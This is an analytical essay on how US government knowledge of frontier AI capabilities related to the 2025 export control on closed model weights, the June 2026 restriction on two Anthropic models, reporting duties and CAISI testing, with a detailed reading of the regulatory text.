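# How government knowledge of frontier AI capabilities shaped export controls on model weights

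## Model weights, export controls and the argument to be tested

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. Whoever holds them can run the model and modify it. In January 2025 the United States put the weights of the most advanced privately held models under export control for the first time. The control was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the US Commerce Department's export controls on items with both civil and military uses. BIS never enforced the weight control and deleted it in November 2026. Between those dates, the Commerce Department used a different legal tool to restrict two models made by Anthropic, a US developer, for 18 days. The question is what officials knew about the abilities of the most capable models, usually called frontier models, and whether that knowledge influenced their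 decisions.

### Weights and access

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever a user enters. Its designers first choose the architecture, meaning the operations and their arrangement. The output is close to meaningless until the model is trained. During training, developers feed in huge amounts of data while an algorithm scores the outputs and adjusts the weights, which set how heavily each operation counts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule that created the weight control, explains that the weights are the valuable part because architectures and supporting code are often public, or at least easier to reverse-engineer than a new set of weights is to train.

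Researchers at RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, interviewed 32 experts on how to protect weights from theft. They describe the weights as combining all the expensive inputs to a model: computing power, data and improvements to algorithms. They cite reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. A thief who copies the weights avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is a small piece of information that many engineers know and that an attacker might infer from the weights anyway. RAND estimated the cost of running the model at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). At that price, the cost of training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures are dated, but the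 argument holds as long as running a model costs far less than making one.

Most people use AI through an app, a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. The weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and users receive only the model's answers. The developer can log requests, refuse some of them, close accounts or withdraw the model. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models for all users worldwide after the Commerce Department restricted them. A developer can't disable a copy of the weights that someone else holds. RAND's researchers stress that whoever holds the weights can abuse the model without restrictions or monitoring. BIS said one reason to treat weights more cautiously than chips is that a thief can copy them and send them anywhere in the world instantly.

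Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download (open-weight models), while others keep them private (closed-weight models). Guarding any particular copy of an open-weight model is pointless, and BIS left these models out of its 2025 export control.

Until 2026, export law treated holding a model's weights differently from using the model. The 2025 rule put no new restrictions on API access. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

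### How US export control works

The United States has controlled exports in peacetime since the start of the Cold War. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) traces the modern system to a 1949 statute meant to protect the domestic economy, further foreign policy and guard national security. Today the State Department licenses munitions and the Treasury administers sanctions. The Commerce Department handles most "dual-use" items, which are goods, software and technology with both civil and military applications. The department's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The previous statute had lapsed in 2001, and presidents had kept the system going by declaring a national emergency. ECRA has no expiry date, and it requires the president to run an interagency process to identify "emerging and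 foundational technologies" that need new controls.

BIS carries out the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which contain the Commerce Control List. Each entry on the list describes an item in technical terms and has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). ECCN 3A090.a, for instance, covers chips above certain scores for processing performance, and BIS created ECCN 4E091 for closed model weights.

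Exporters may need a licence for an item on the list, depending on the destination, the buyer and the intended use, but listing does not ban the export. The outcome then depends largely on the review policy. Officials expect to grant the licence under a presumption of approval, unless something counts against it, and to refuse it under a presumption of denial. Case-by-case review starts with neither presumption. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) shows how officials can combine these policies. For many countries, BIS planned to presume approval of chip exports until the country had used up a fixed allocation, and to deny applications after that. For countries under a US arms embargo, it kept a presumption of denial whatever the quantity. Because the review policy is separate from the list,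 BIS can tighten or relax a control without changing which items need a licence. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy for certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

A licence exception lets an exporter that meets set conditions export without applying for a licence. The 2025 rule had one exception for companies in 18 allied countries and territories, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and another for small orders. The White House estimated the limit for small orders at roughly 1,700 advanced chips a year for each buyer, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

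An export need not cross a border. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, the section of the EAR that defines the term, giving a foreign person inside the United States access to controlled technology or source code is a "deemed export". The law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An American laboratory may therefore need a licence before one of its own engineers can see certain files. (Object code, the machine-readable form of a program, falls outside this definition.)

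BIS normally does all of this through published rules, but it can act faster with an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that specified exports now need a licence. Several sections of part 744 of the regulations, published in the eCFR as *Control Policy*, grant this power. The section on nuclear uses says BIS may notify persons "individually by specific notice" when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will end up in a forbidden activity. An official can give the notice orally if a written version follows within two working days. Parallel clauses cover missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military intelligence. Letters are well suited to acting on new information about one product because they need no public comment period and no technical definition that would fit other companies. They also leave little for outsiders to read afterwards.

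The countries that matter most here belong to Country Group D:5, the destinations under a US arms embargo. China is in the group, along with Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* shows that BIS copies the group's members from the State Department's list of embargoes. Macau is not in the group, but BIS's chip rules treat it the same way.

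### Timeline

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. On 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it announced the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", or Diffusion Rule, which extended the chip controls worldwide and added the control on closed weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, though the text stayed in the regulations (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). On 12 June 2026 Commerce sent Anthropic an is-informed letter covering its Mythos and Fable models, and it lifted the restrictions at the end of the month (The American Bazaar, *Trump administration reverses restrictions on Anthropic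 AI models*, 2026). On 19 November 2026 BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and put new limits on overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

### The four-step argument

One worry about this history runs as follows.

1. Governments learn what frontier models can do through reports. A developer, a tester or another firm passes on what it has found, usually in confidence.
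2. That knowledge changes what governments control.
3. Rival governments read the controls as escalation, a hostile step that calls for a response, whatever the officials who wrote them intended.
4. Those rivals respond by racing harder.

If all four premises hold, telling governments about dangerous capabilities speeds up the competition that makes those capabilities dangerous. Supporters of telling governments recommend it as a safety measure and seldom consider this effect. But the conclusion depends on every premise, so someone who gives each one a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 24 percent chance.

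The premises also call for different kinds of evidence. The first is about channels of information, and the record can show who told whom. The third is about perception in Beijing and elsewhere, so evidence of American intentions cannot settle it. The fourth is about what would have happened without the controls. If a rival was already spending as fast as it could, a control did not make it race harder, even if its officials publicly blame the control.

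The second premise is the main difficulty. Even if officials knew something before they acted, they may have acted for other reasons. There are three competing accounts of the same events. In the first, officials learned that models could do something dangerous and restricted them for that reason. In the second, officials already wanted the controls, perhaps as the next move in a China policy that dates from 2022, and used the findings about capability to justify them. In the third, commerce, diplomacy and enforcement scandals determined the policy, and what anyone knew about the models had little effect.

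Each account fits at least one episode. The June 2026 letter seems to fit the first account. Mayer Brown's lawyers, drawing on press reports, say the letter followed a US company's warning to senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. The Diffusion Rule fits the second account more easily. BIS cited intelligence and homeland security assessments from 2024 in support of the rule, but it also described controls on large clusters of chips as "a logical extension" of what it had been doing since October 2022.

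The withdrawal of May 2025 is evidence for the third account, since it came amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule of November 2026 may also be evidence for it. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. ("Super intelligence" is the term that US agencies now use for AI, under an executive order.) Commerce's own experts may therefore not have been the people whose knowledge of models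 mattered.

### Evidence that could separate the accounts

Timing is the most obvious test. If knowledge caused a control, the control should come soon after officials learned something new, and it should target what they learned. If officials already wanted the control, drafts or near-identical proposals should predate the finding. Under the third account, the control should coincide with elections, lobbying, trade talks or prosecutions. But companies report capabilities in confidence, so a control with no apparent trigger may have followed an unpublished briefing.

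Officials' stated reasons are weaker evidence of their motives than they seem, because ECRA directs BIS towards technologies that could pose a serious threat to national security. This gives officials a legal motive to cite danger whatever their real reasons. A general remark that AI could help someone build a weapon fits all three accounts. A reason is more informative if it cites a named model or a particular test result, or if it has nothing to do with danger. Commerce gave reasons unrelated to danger in May 2025. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the audit office of Congress, the department called the Diffusion Rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it was acting to keep the United States ahead in AI.

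The first account holds that governments restrict models when they learn that the models are dangerous. The hardest cases for it are those in which knowledge grew and controls loosened. The weight control went unenforced from May 2025, while models improved to the point where Commerce took emergency action against two of them. During that period BIS also relaxed its policy on some chips for China. Then, five months after the Anthropic letter, it deleted the entry for model weights.

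It does not quite refute the account, because knowledge can also give officials reason to loosen controls. Officials who believe their country is far ahead may decide that it can safely sell more, or that a broad control would do more harm than good. They may also conclude that they were controlling the wrong thing. The warning of June 2026 concerned what people could do with a model through ordinary access, which the Diffusion Rule had deliberately left unrestricted. Distinguishing these possibilities requires evidence of what officials believed about the models and the American lead when they made their decisions.

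## What the US government knew about frontier models and how it learned it

The first premise is that governments learn what frontier models can do from confidential reports. From January 2024 to January 2025, the US government required the largest developers to submit such reports. Since then, developers have mostly shared information voluntarily.

Officials have other ways of learning about models. The government's own testers measure what a model can do, often before its release. Intelligence agencies assess how hostile states and terrorists might use AI. Officials can also read developers' announcements, research papers and benchmark scores like anyone else. The four-step argument depends on which of these sources a control was based on. If BIS could have written the Diffusion Rule from published material alone, then no confidential report of a capability caused it, and the argument fails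 for that rule at the first step.

The government also knows much more about American models than about foreign ones, partly because it can order American companies, but not Chinese ones, to answer questions. When a Chinese developer publishes its weights, American testers can download and examine the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, has published comparisons of Chinese and American models, as Senator Budd's office noted in its *CAISI Letter* (2026). If a foreign developer keeps its weights private, officials depend on intelligence, the developer's own claims and whatever they can learn by using the product. Their estimates of the American lead are therefore limited mainly by how little they know about foreign models.

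### The reporting duty of 2024

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or planned to. These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the values a model learns, mostly weights) that are good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to be. A company can't be sure before training whether its model will fit that description, so the reporting duty depended on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

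In the Federal Register (2024), the government's journal of rules and notices, BIS summarised what the companies had to disclose. They had to describe current and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers, and report who owned and held the model weights and how they guarded them. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harmful things, and describe what they had done to improve those results. A general clause covered any other information about safety, reliability or national security.

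BIS wanted red-team results on four dangers: whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop biological weapons, whether it could find software flaws and write code to exploit them, whether it could use software to influence real or virtual events, and whether it could replicate itself. Full results would have given officials much of what a developer knew about the dangers of its own models. Separately, anyone who acquired or built a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

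The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president compel information from companies to study whether American industry can support national defence. The president had delegated this power to Commerce, which had passed it to BIS, so the reports went to the bureau that writes export controls. BIS issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 and had collected answers by September at the latest, four months before it announced the Diffusion Rule.

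It is less clear how much the answers revealed about dangerous abilities. In January 2025 BIS still called models trained on 10^26 operations the "next generation". If that was right, companies answering in early 2024 could describe plans for models above the threshold but had few or no finished ones to test. Some may have sent red-team results for smaller models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then tried to make the reports routine. Its *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required companies to notify it every quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. BIS would send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that no longer met the thresholds would keep filing until it had sent seven reports of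 no change. The proposal covered clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that peak would perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days.

Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and BIS seems never to have finalized the rule. FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231*, which lists the official documents in the case, shows only the proposal. In that proposal, BIS described only one round of reporting, the January 2024 survey.

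### Limits on using the reports

BIS called the information it sought from companies "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act forbids BIS to publish or disclose confidential business information. BIS treated survey answers as such information and promised the same protection for the quarterly reports.

But a ban on disclosing the answers does not by itself prevent BIS from using them. The bureau described no rule that would keep its export-control staff from reading them, or keep it from relying on them when it drafted a control. Most of its industry surveys already ask about export controls.

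The purposes BIS gave for the collection suggest otherwise. It justified the reports by the needs of the defence industry. It wanted to know whether military suppliers could get good models, whether those models were reliable and secure, and how to prepare for adversaries who used AI to develop weapons. It didn't mention export licensing. One purpose does overlap with the control on model weights, because BIS also wanted to know whether safeguards were adequate to prevent foreign adversaries from stealing models. It left open whether it could lawfully refuse a licence because of a survey answer.

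### Government tests before the Diffusion Rule

The government began testing frontier models itself in 2024. The AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another part of Commerce. In August it announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It and its British counterpart then tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and it published the results in November and December. Both companies took part voluntarily.

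Other agencies shared in this work through a taskforce the institute set up, called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence. Agencies could therefore share what they learned about a model, and an intelligence agency could base its view partly on a civilian test.

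The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open-weight model, and BIS assigned that comparison to the institute and the Department of Energy. BIS thus planned to use government measurements to decide which models the control covered, but it cited none to explain why the control was necessary.

### The evidence BIS cited in January 2025

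The Bureau of Industry and Security explained its reasons for the Diffusion Rule in a 14-page preamble, where it supported its main factual claims about AI as follows.

| BIS's claim | Support that BIS gave |
|---|---|
| AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction | The intelligence community's annual threat assessment (5 February 2024) and a Homeland Security report (26 April 2024) |
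| AI could support hacking, military operations and mass surveillance | The same threat assessment |
| Existing models "have shown concerning capabilities" | None |
| Models trained on 10^26 operations will make dangerous activities significantly easier | Agreement among unnamed technical experts in government |
| The best open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones | An assessment by Commerce and other agencies |
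| By 2030, developers plan to build clusters many times larger than existing ones | None |
| Chinese companies buy chips through foreign subsidiaries | "Credible open-source reporting" |

BIS used the threat assessment and the Homeland Security report, both public, for general statements about what AI could or might do. In the preamble, it did not name any model, cite any test result or company report, or mention its own survey. It quoted Executive Order 14110, which had created the reporting duty, only for the definition of model weights.

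The judgement about the next generation of models comes closest to a finding about capability, but it is a forecast, and BIS did not name the experts or give their reasoning. The experts may have extrapolated from confidential tests of existing models or from the published trend that models improve with more compute.

BIS made several claims without citing a source on subjects that companies had to report on. It wrote that companies already stored the weights of models below the threshold in locations around the world, and that developers of the most advanced closed models held theirs closely. The order had required developers to report who held their weights. BIS also limited how much computing power certain approved data-centre operators could install in each country. It wanted these limits to stay about 12 months behind the clusters that the most advanced models would need, and it based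 them on "an extensive analysis" of how fast such clusters would grow. The limit rose eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. BIS could have taken the figures for this analysis from the survey, but also from developers' public announcements.

BIS's silence about company reports is only weak evidence that it didn't use them. The law barred it from disclosing the survey answers, so a preamble based on the survey could look much like one written without it. But BIS did describe other confidential work in general terms, writing that it had spent a year studying possible controls with the intelligence agencies and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. It could have mentioned information from developers in the same way, and it did not. Testimony or working papers from the officials who drafted the rule would be much better evidence than anything in the preamble.

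BIS was even vaguer about rivals' models. It expected foreign developers to keep releasing more powerful models, and it had "found" that many of these developers were training on chips made with US technology. It did not estimate how far behind China's models were.

On this evidence, the first premise is only partly true for 2024. Developers did report confidentially to BIS, the bureau responsible for export controls, but BIS could have made its public case for controlling weights without those reports.

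### From compulsion to agreement

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, a week after BIS announced the Diffusion Rule. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists the order as defunct. The Defense Production Act was still in force, so BIS could in principle have sent out another survey, but it was no longer under orders to do so. The administration had already dropped the government's standing demand for reports on what such models could do when it announced the withdrawal of the weight control that May.

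The government's testing agreements with AI developers survived the change of administration. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and CAISI later renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the new administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings and let evaluators from other agencies take part.

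Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. BIS controlled weights partly because whoever has them can more easily remove the safeguards, so a test without safeguards shows roughly what a thief could do with a stolen copy. The government was therefore learning more about the danger of stolen weights during the same months that it left the control on weights unenforced. The number of evaluations doesn't indicate their results, so CAISI's findings may have been reassuring.

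NIST said the agreements would promote information-sharing and voluntary product improvements, and would give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of international competition. It did not mention export controls. BIS and CAISI are both in the Commerce Department, which would make it easier for CAISI to share a finding with BIS, but that is not evidence that BIS acted on one.

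There are also reasons to doubt that CAISI had much influence. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that the American system for vetting models has little effect on outcomes. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Transformer links the removal in part to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as SC Media reported in *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. In May the Commerce Department removed a description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

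In June 2026 the public lost access to most information about this work. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out a new executive order. On 30 June Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter to two White House officials about the reported halt, in which the senator argued that understanding frontier AI would only become more important. The pause applied to publication, so officials may have kept learning as much as before.

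### The order of June 2026

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking ability. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access, under terms that protect their confidential information, for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. They also work with the government to choose those partners. The order does not authorise the government to require a licence or approval for releasing a model.

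Biden's order set a public threshold, measured in training compute, and required companies to report on several dangers. Trump's order covers only hacking and uses a secret threshold based on a model's measured ability. In one respect it is better for learning about capabilities, because officials examine the model themselves instead of reading the developer's account of it, but the order compels nothing, so a developer can decline.

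CAISI had already done about 40 evaluations before the order, although *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) calls the order the administration's "first direct engagement" with evaluating frontier models before release. The larger change was to put an intelligence agency in charge of the decision. Commerce's voluntary programme was already testing models before release (Insurance Journal, *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order*, 2026), but the order made Commerce one of several departments to consult. The NSA probably knew some of the models already, because it had continued to work with Anthropic after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved in March to remove the company from military work.

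An earlier draft of the order would have given the government more time with each model. It allowed up to 90 days of access, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), while some industry officials had wanted 14. Trump refused to sign that draft on 21 May. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and everyone else, and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. In the four-step argument, knowledge of capabilities leads to policy, but here the influence seems to have run the other way, with concern for the American lead limiting how long officials could study a model before its release.

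Commerce restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only ten days after Trump signed the order. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) calls this a "chaotic" ban on foreigners' use of Fable. The warning that preceded the restriction came from another American company and reached officials outside the new framework, which they were still designing. The episode nonetheless fits the first premise well.

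The White House finished the framework in early August and reviewed it with several large technology companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework it reviewed today* that the White House had no plans to publish it. The executive order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework itself, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), so keeping the framework private was the White House's choice. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) says the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Outsiders, including much of the industry, don't know which models the framework covers, where the threshold lies or who the trusted partners are. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that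 the text was still unpublished on 10 September.

This secrecy makes it harder to test whether knowledge leads to controls, because outsiders might see a restriction without the NSA result behind it. They also can't tell how much access the NSA has. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in late August the agency's deputy director said it wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part. The remark suggests that some developers were still holding models back.

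## What the January 2025 rule required for closed model weights

The Diffusion Rule required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to any foreign country, but exempted most of the companies likely to have such weights. The relevant clauses are scattered through the Export Administration Regulations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) summarised some of them inaccurately in the rule's preamble. Where the two differ, the regulatory text is the law. BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster noted, so it never had to settle what the unclear clauses meant.

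### The models that ECCN 4E091 covered

ECCN 4E091 covers the parameters of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS uses "parameters" here to mean weights. "Operations" are the calculations in initial training and any later training, such as fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, usually on a narrower set of data. Collecting and sorting the training data doesn't count.

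BIS included a formula for counting operations. In a simple network with N weights, processing one piece of data takes 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N, so training on D pieces of data takes 6ND operations. By this formula, a model with one trillion weights would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

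BIS anticipated that developers might try to stay below the threshold by using a large model to generate training data for a smaller one. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data that one other model had generated, the developer had to count the operations spent generating that data toward the model's total. If the generating model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. For example, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, mostly on the output of a closed model trained with 8 × 10^25, would count as more than 1.1 × 10^26 and need a licence. If several closed models had supplied the data, the developer counted only the training operations of the largest, and never counted the same operation twice.

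Published weights were outside the control, because BIS judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. Anyone could also train a published model further and keep the result private, up to a limit. The limit was 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or 25 percent of the compute needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. (In the preamble, BIS gave the first figure as 2 × 10^25.)

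BIS also excluded closed models that were behind the best open-weight model. A closed model was exempt if it was trained with less compute than a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best open-weight model on a set of common benchmarks. In January 2025 this exempted nothing above the threshold of 10^26 operations, since BIS knew of no open-weight model trained on more than that. But the threshold would have risen as open-weight models improved. If matching the best one had come to require 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained on less than that would have become exempt. BIS specified that the threshold should not fall again when training methods became more efficient.

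A company could apply this exemption itself only if BIS had published guidance, or if the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy had published a technical opinion. Otherwise it had to ask BIS to classify the model. These requests would have given export officials a new source of information about closed models, because a company could hardly show that it qualified without disclosing how much compute it had used.

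### The licence requirement and the review policy

Section 742.6(a)(13) of the EAR requires a licence to send covered weights to any foreign destination, move them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country. BIS justified the control on grounds of "regional stability", one of the standard reasons in the EAR, and added an anti-terrorism control for a few countries such as Iran and North Korea.

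The section made an exception for deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partner countries and territories. The partners were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. A laboratory headquartered in California therefore didn't need a licence under this section to let a permanent employee from China work with its weights. The exception didn't mention visiting researchers, and it didn't cover the American offices of companies headquartered in other countries.

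BIS described its policy for reviewing applications in several incompatible ways:

- One passage of the preamble announces a presumption of denial for every application involving covered weights, and cites a paragraph of section 742.6 that the rule did not amend.
- Another passage announces a presumption of approval for destinations in the United States and the partner countries, and a presumption of denial for all others.
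- The clause on weights trained abroad refers to section 742.6(b)(10). But that paragraph sets the policy for chips and related items, and weights are not among the items it covers.

Section 742.6(b)(14) set a presumption of denial for exports of weights to any end user that had its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, outside the United States and the partner countries. The presumption depended on where the company was based rather than where the weights were going, so a Brazilian company would have faced it even if it wanted to keep the weights in Germany.

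Section 742.6(b)(14) sets no policy for companies based in the United States or a partner country. These companies would seldom have needed a licence, but an American company would have needed one to place covered weights in its own Shanghai office. Under the preamble's version of the policy, which depends on the destination, BIS would have presumed denial. BIS would probably have refused the application under section 742.6(b)(14) too, since keeping the weights out of China was one of the rule's main purposes.

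### Weights trained outside the United States

BIS used a "foreign direct product" rule to extend the control beyond weights from the United States to models that foreign laboratories trained on chips made with American technology. Rules of this type apply US export law to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment.

Section 734.9(l) treated a data centre as a factory and its chips and servers as major components of the factory. If a data centre abroad trained a covered model on advanced chips that were subject to the EAR, the weights became subject to the EAR too, wherever they were sent next. The chips could be made outside the United States, because a separate foreign direct product rule already brought many chips made abroad with American technology under US law, and BIS extended that rule to chips going anywhere in the world.

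A note to the section extends it to weights that have been fine-tuned, quantized (stored with fewer digits to save memory) or otherwise modified after training. BIS added in the preamble that the section would apply even if the modification was done on uncontrolled hardware. Otherwise, a foreign laboratory could have argued that a modified copy was a new product outside the rule. But a laboratory that trained its model entirely on chips beyond US jurisdiction would have escaped the rule.

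BIS pointed out that being subject to the EAR did not necessarily mean a laboratory needed a licence. A Japanese laboratory's weights, for example, could fall under US law and still qualify for an exception. BIS would have had trouble applying the rule to foreign laboratories that did not disclose their training compute, because the rule did not require them to report it. BIS would have had to use chip records, intelligence or public announcements to identify which models were large enough to be covered.

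### Licence Exception AIA

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) offered only one licence exception for covered weights, called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, or AIA. It let a company based in the United States or a partner country receive covered weights without a licence if the receiving office or data centre was outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and the facility storing the weights met BIS's security guidelines. Companies could use the exception as soon as BIS published the rule, according to its guidance page for exporters, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

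Under the regulation, the AIA exception depended on who received the weights, whereas the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described it in its press release as covering exports "by companies headquartered in the United States and certain allies and partners". This difference would not affect a laboratory moving its own model to its own data centre, but it would affect an American laboratory that wanted to give a copy of its weights to an Indian bank. The regulation required a licence for that transfer, and BIS would presume denial, although the press release's description would have allowed the transfer without one.

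The drafting was also loose about subsidiaries. Read literally, section 740.27(a)(3) covers a company if either it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States or a partner country. A Japanese company with a Chinese parent would then qualify. BIS wrote in the preamble that such companies could not use the exception, which was surely its intent.

Exporters who used the AIA licence exception to send chips had to get a signed certification from the buyer and, for large orders, pass it on to BIS. Those requirements did not apply to weights, so companies had to keep records of their use of the exception but did not have to tell BIS that they had moved a model or where it had gone. BIS wanted a worldwide licence requirement for chips partly to see where they went and who was using them, but it would not have had this information for most lawful movements of frontier weights.

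### Storage and security conditions

The security guidelines for storing weights are in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of Supplement No. 10 to part 748. BIS wrote the supplement for "validated end users", which are data-centre companies that it approves in advance to receive large numbers of chips. But any company that used AIA for weights had to follow these three paragraphs, whether or not it had that status. As the exception was worded, this applied even in Germany or Japan. Companies had until 15 January 2026 to comply, eight months after the licence requirement was due to apply.

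Paragraph 14 sets a baseline for the whole data centre, which must meet the standards of FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's security programme for cloud services, along with nine additional controls from the government's standard catalogue. An accredited outside assessor must confirm this every year. The company must treat the weights and its secret training methods as information whose theft, alteration or loss would do severe damage. It must also have tools to detect tampering and a plan to prevent anyone from seizing its chips. Server rooms can't have windows, and the site must have either a 24-hour guard patrol or a perimeter alarm system with a 15-minute response time.

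Paragraph 15 deals with theft over a network. The company must keep covered weights on dedicated devices that no other organisation uses. It must also review every interface through which someone could reach the weights, directly or indirectly, and work out the rate at which each needs to send out data for its legitimate purpose. It must then limit each interface to that rate and monitor the traffic.

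A stricter condition applied if an interface's permitted data rate would let someone extract the full weights within six months. The company could then offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API, for purposes such as querying or fine-tuning the model, and had to secure that API against attempts to copy the model. For example, a model with one trillion weights stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. Copying it in six months requires only about 127 kilobytes per second, which is slower than most home internet connections. Nearly any commercially useful interface to a model of that size would therefore have needed the stricter protection.

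Paragraph 18 requires the company to have a plan for vetting everyone with access to the data centre or its systems, and a programme for detecting insider threats. The company should not give unescorted access to people under US sanctions, or to anyone who has worked for an organisation on certain US blacklists or for a government, military or intelligence service in Macau or an embargoed country. People who have worked for private companies based in those places can have access only after extra checks on their remaining ties.

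All these conditions protected against theft, and none depended on what a particular model could do. A harmless covered model needed the same guards, devices and staff checks as a dangerous one.

### Training models for foreign customers

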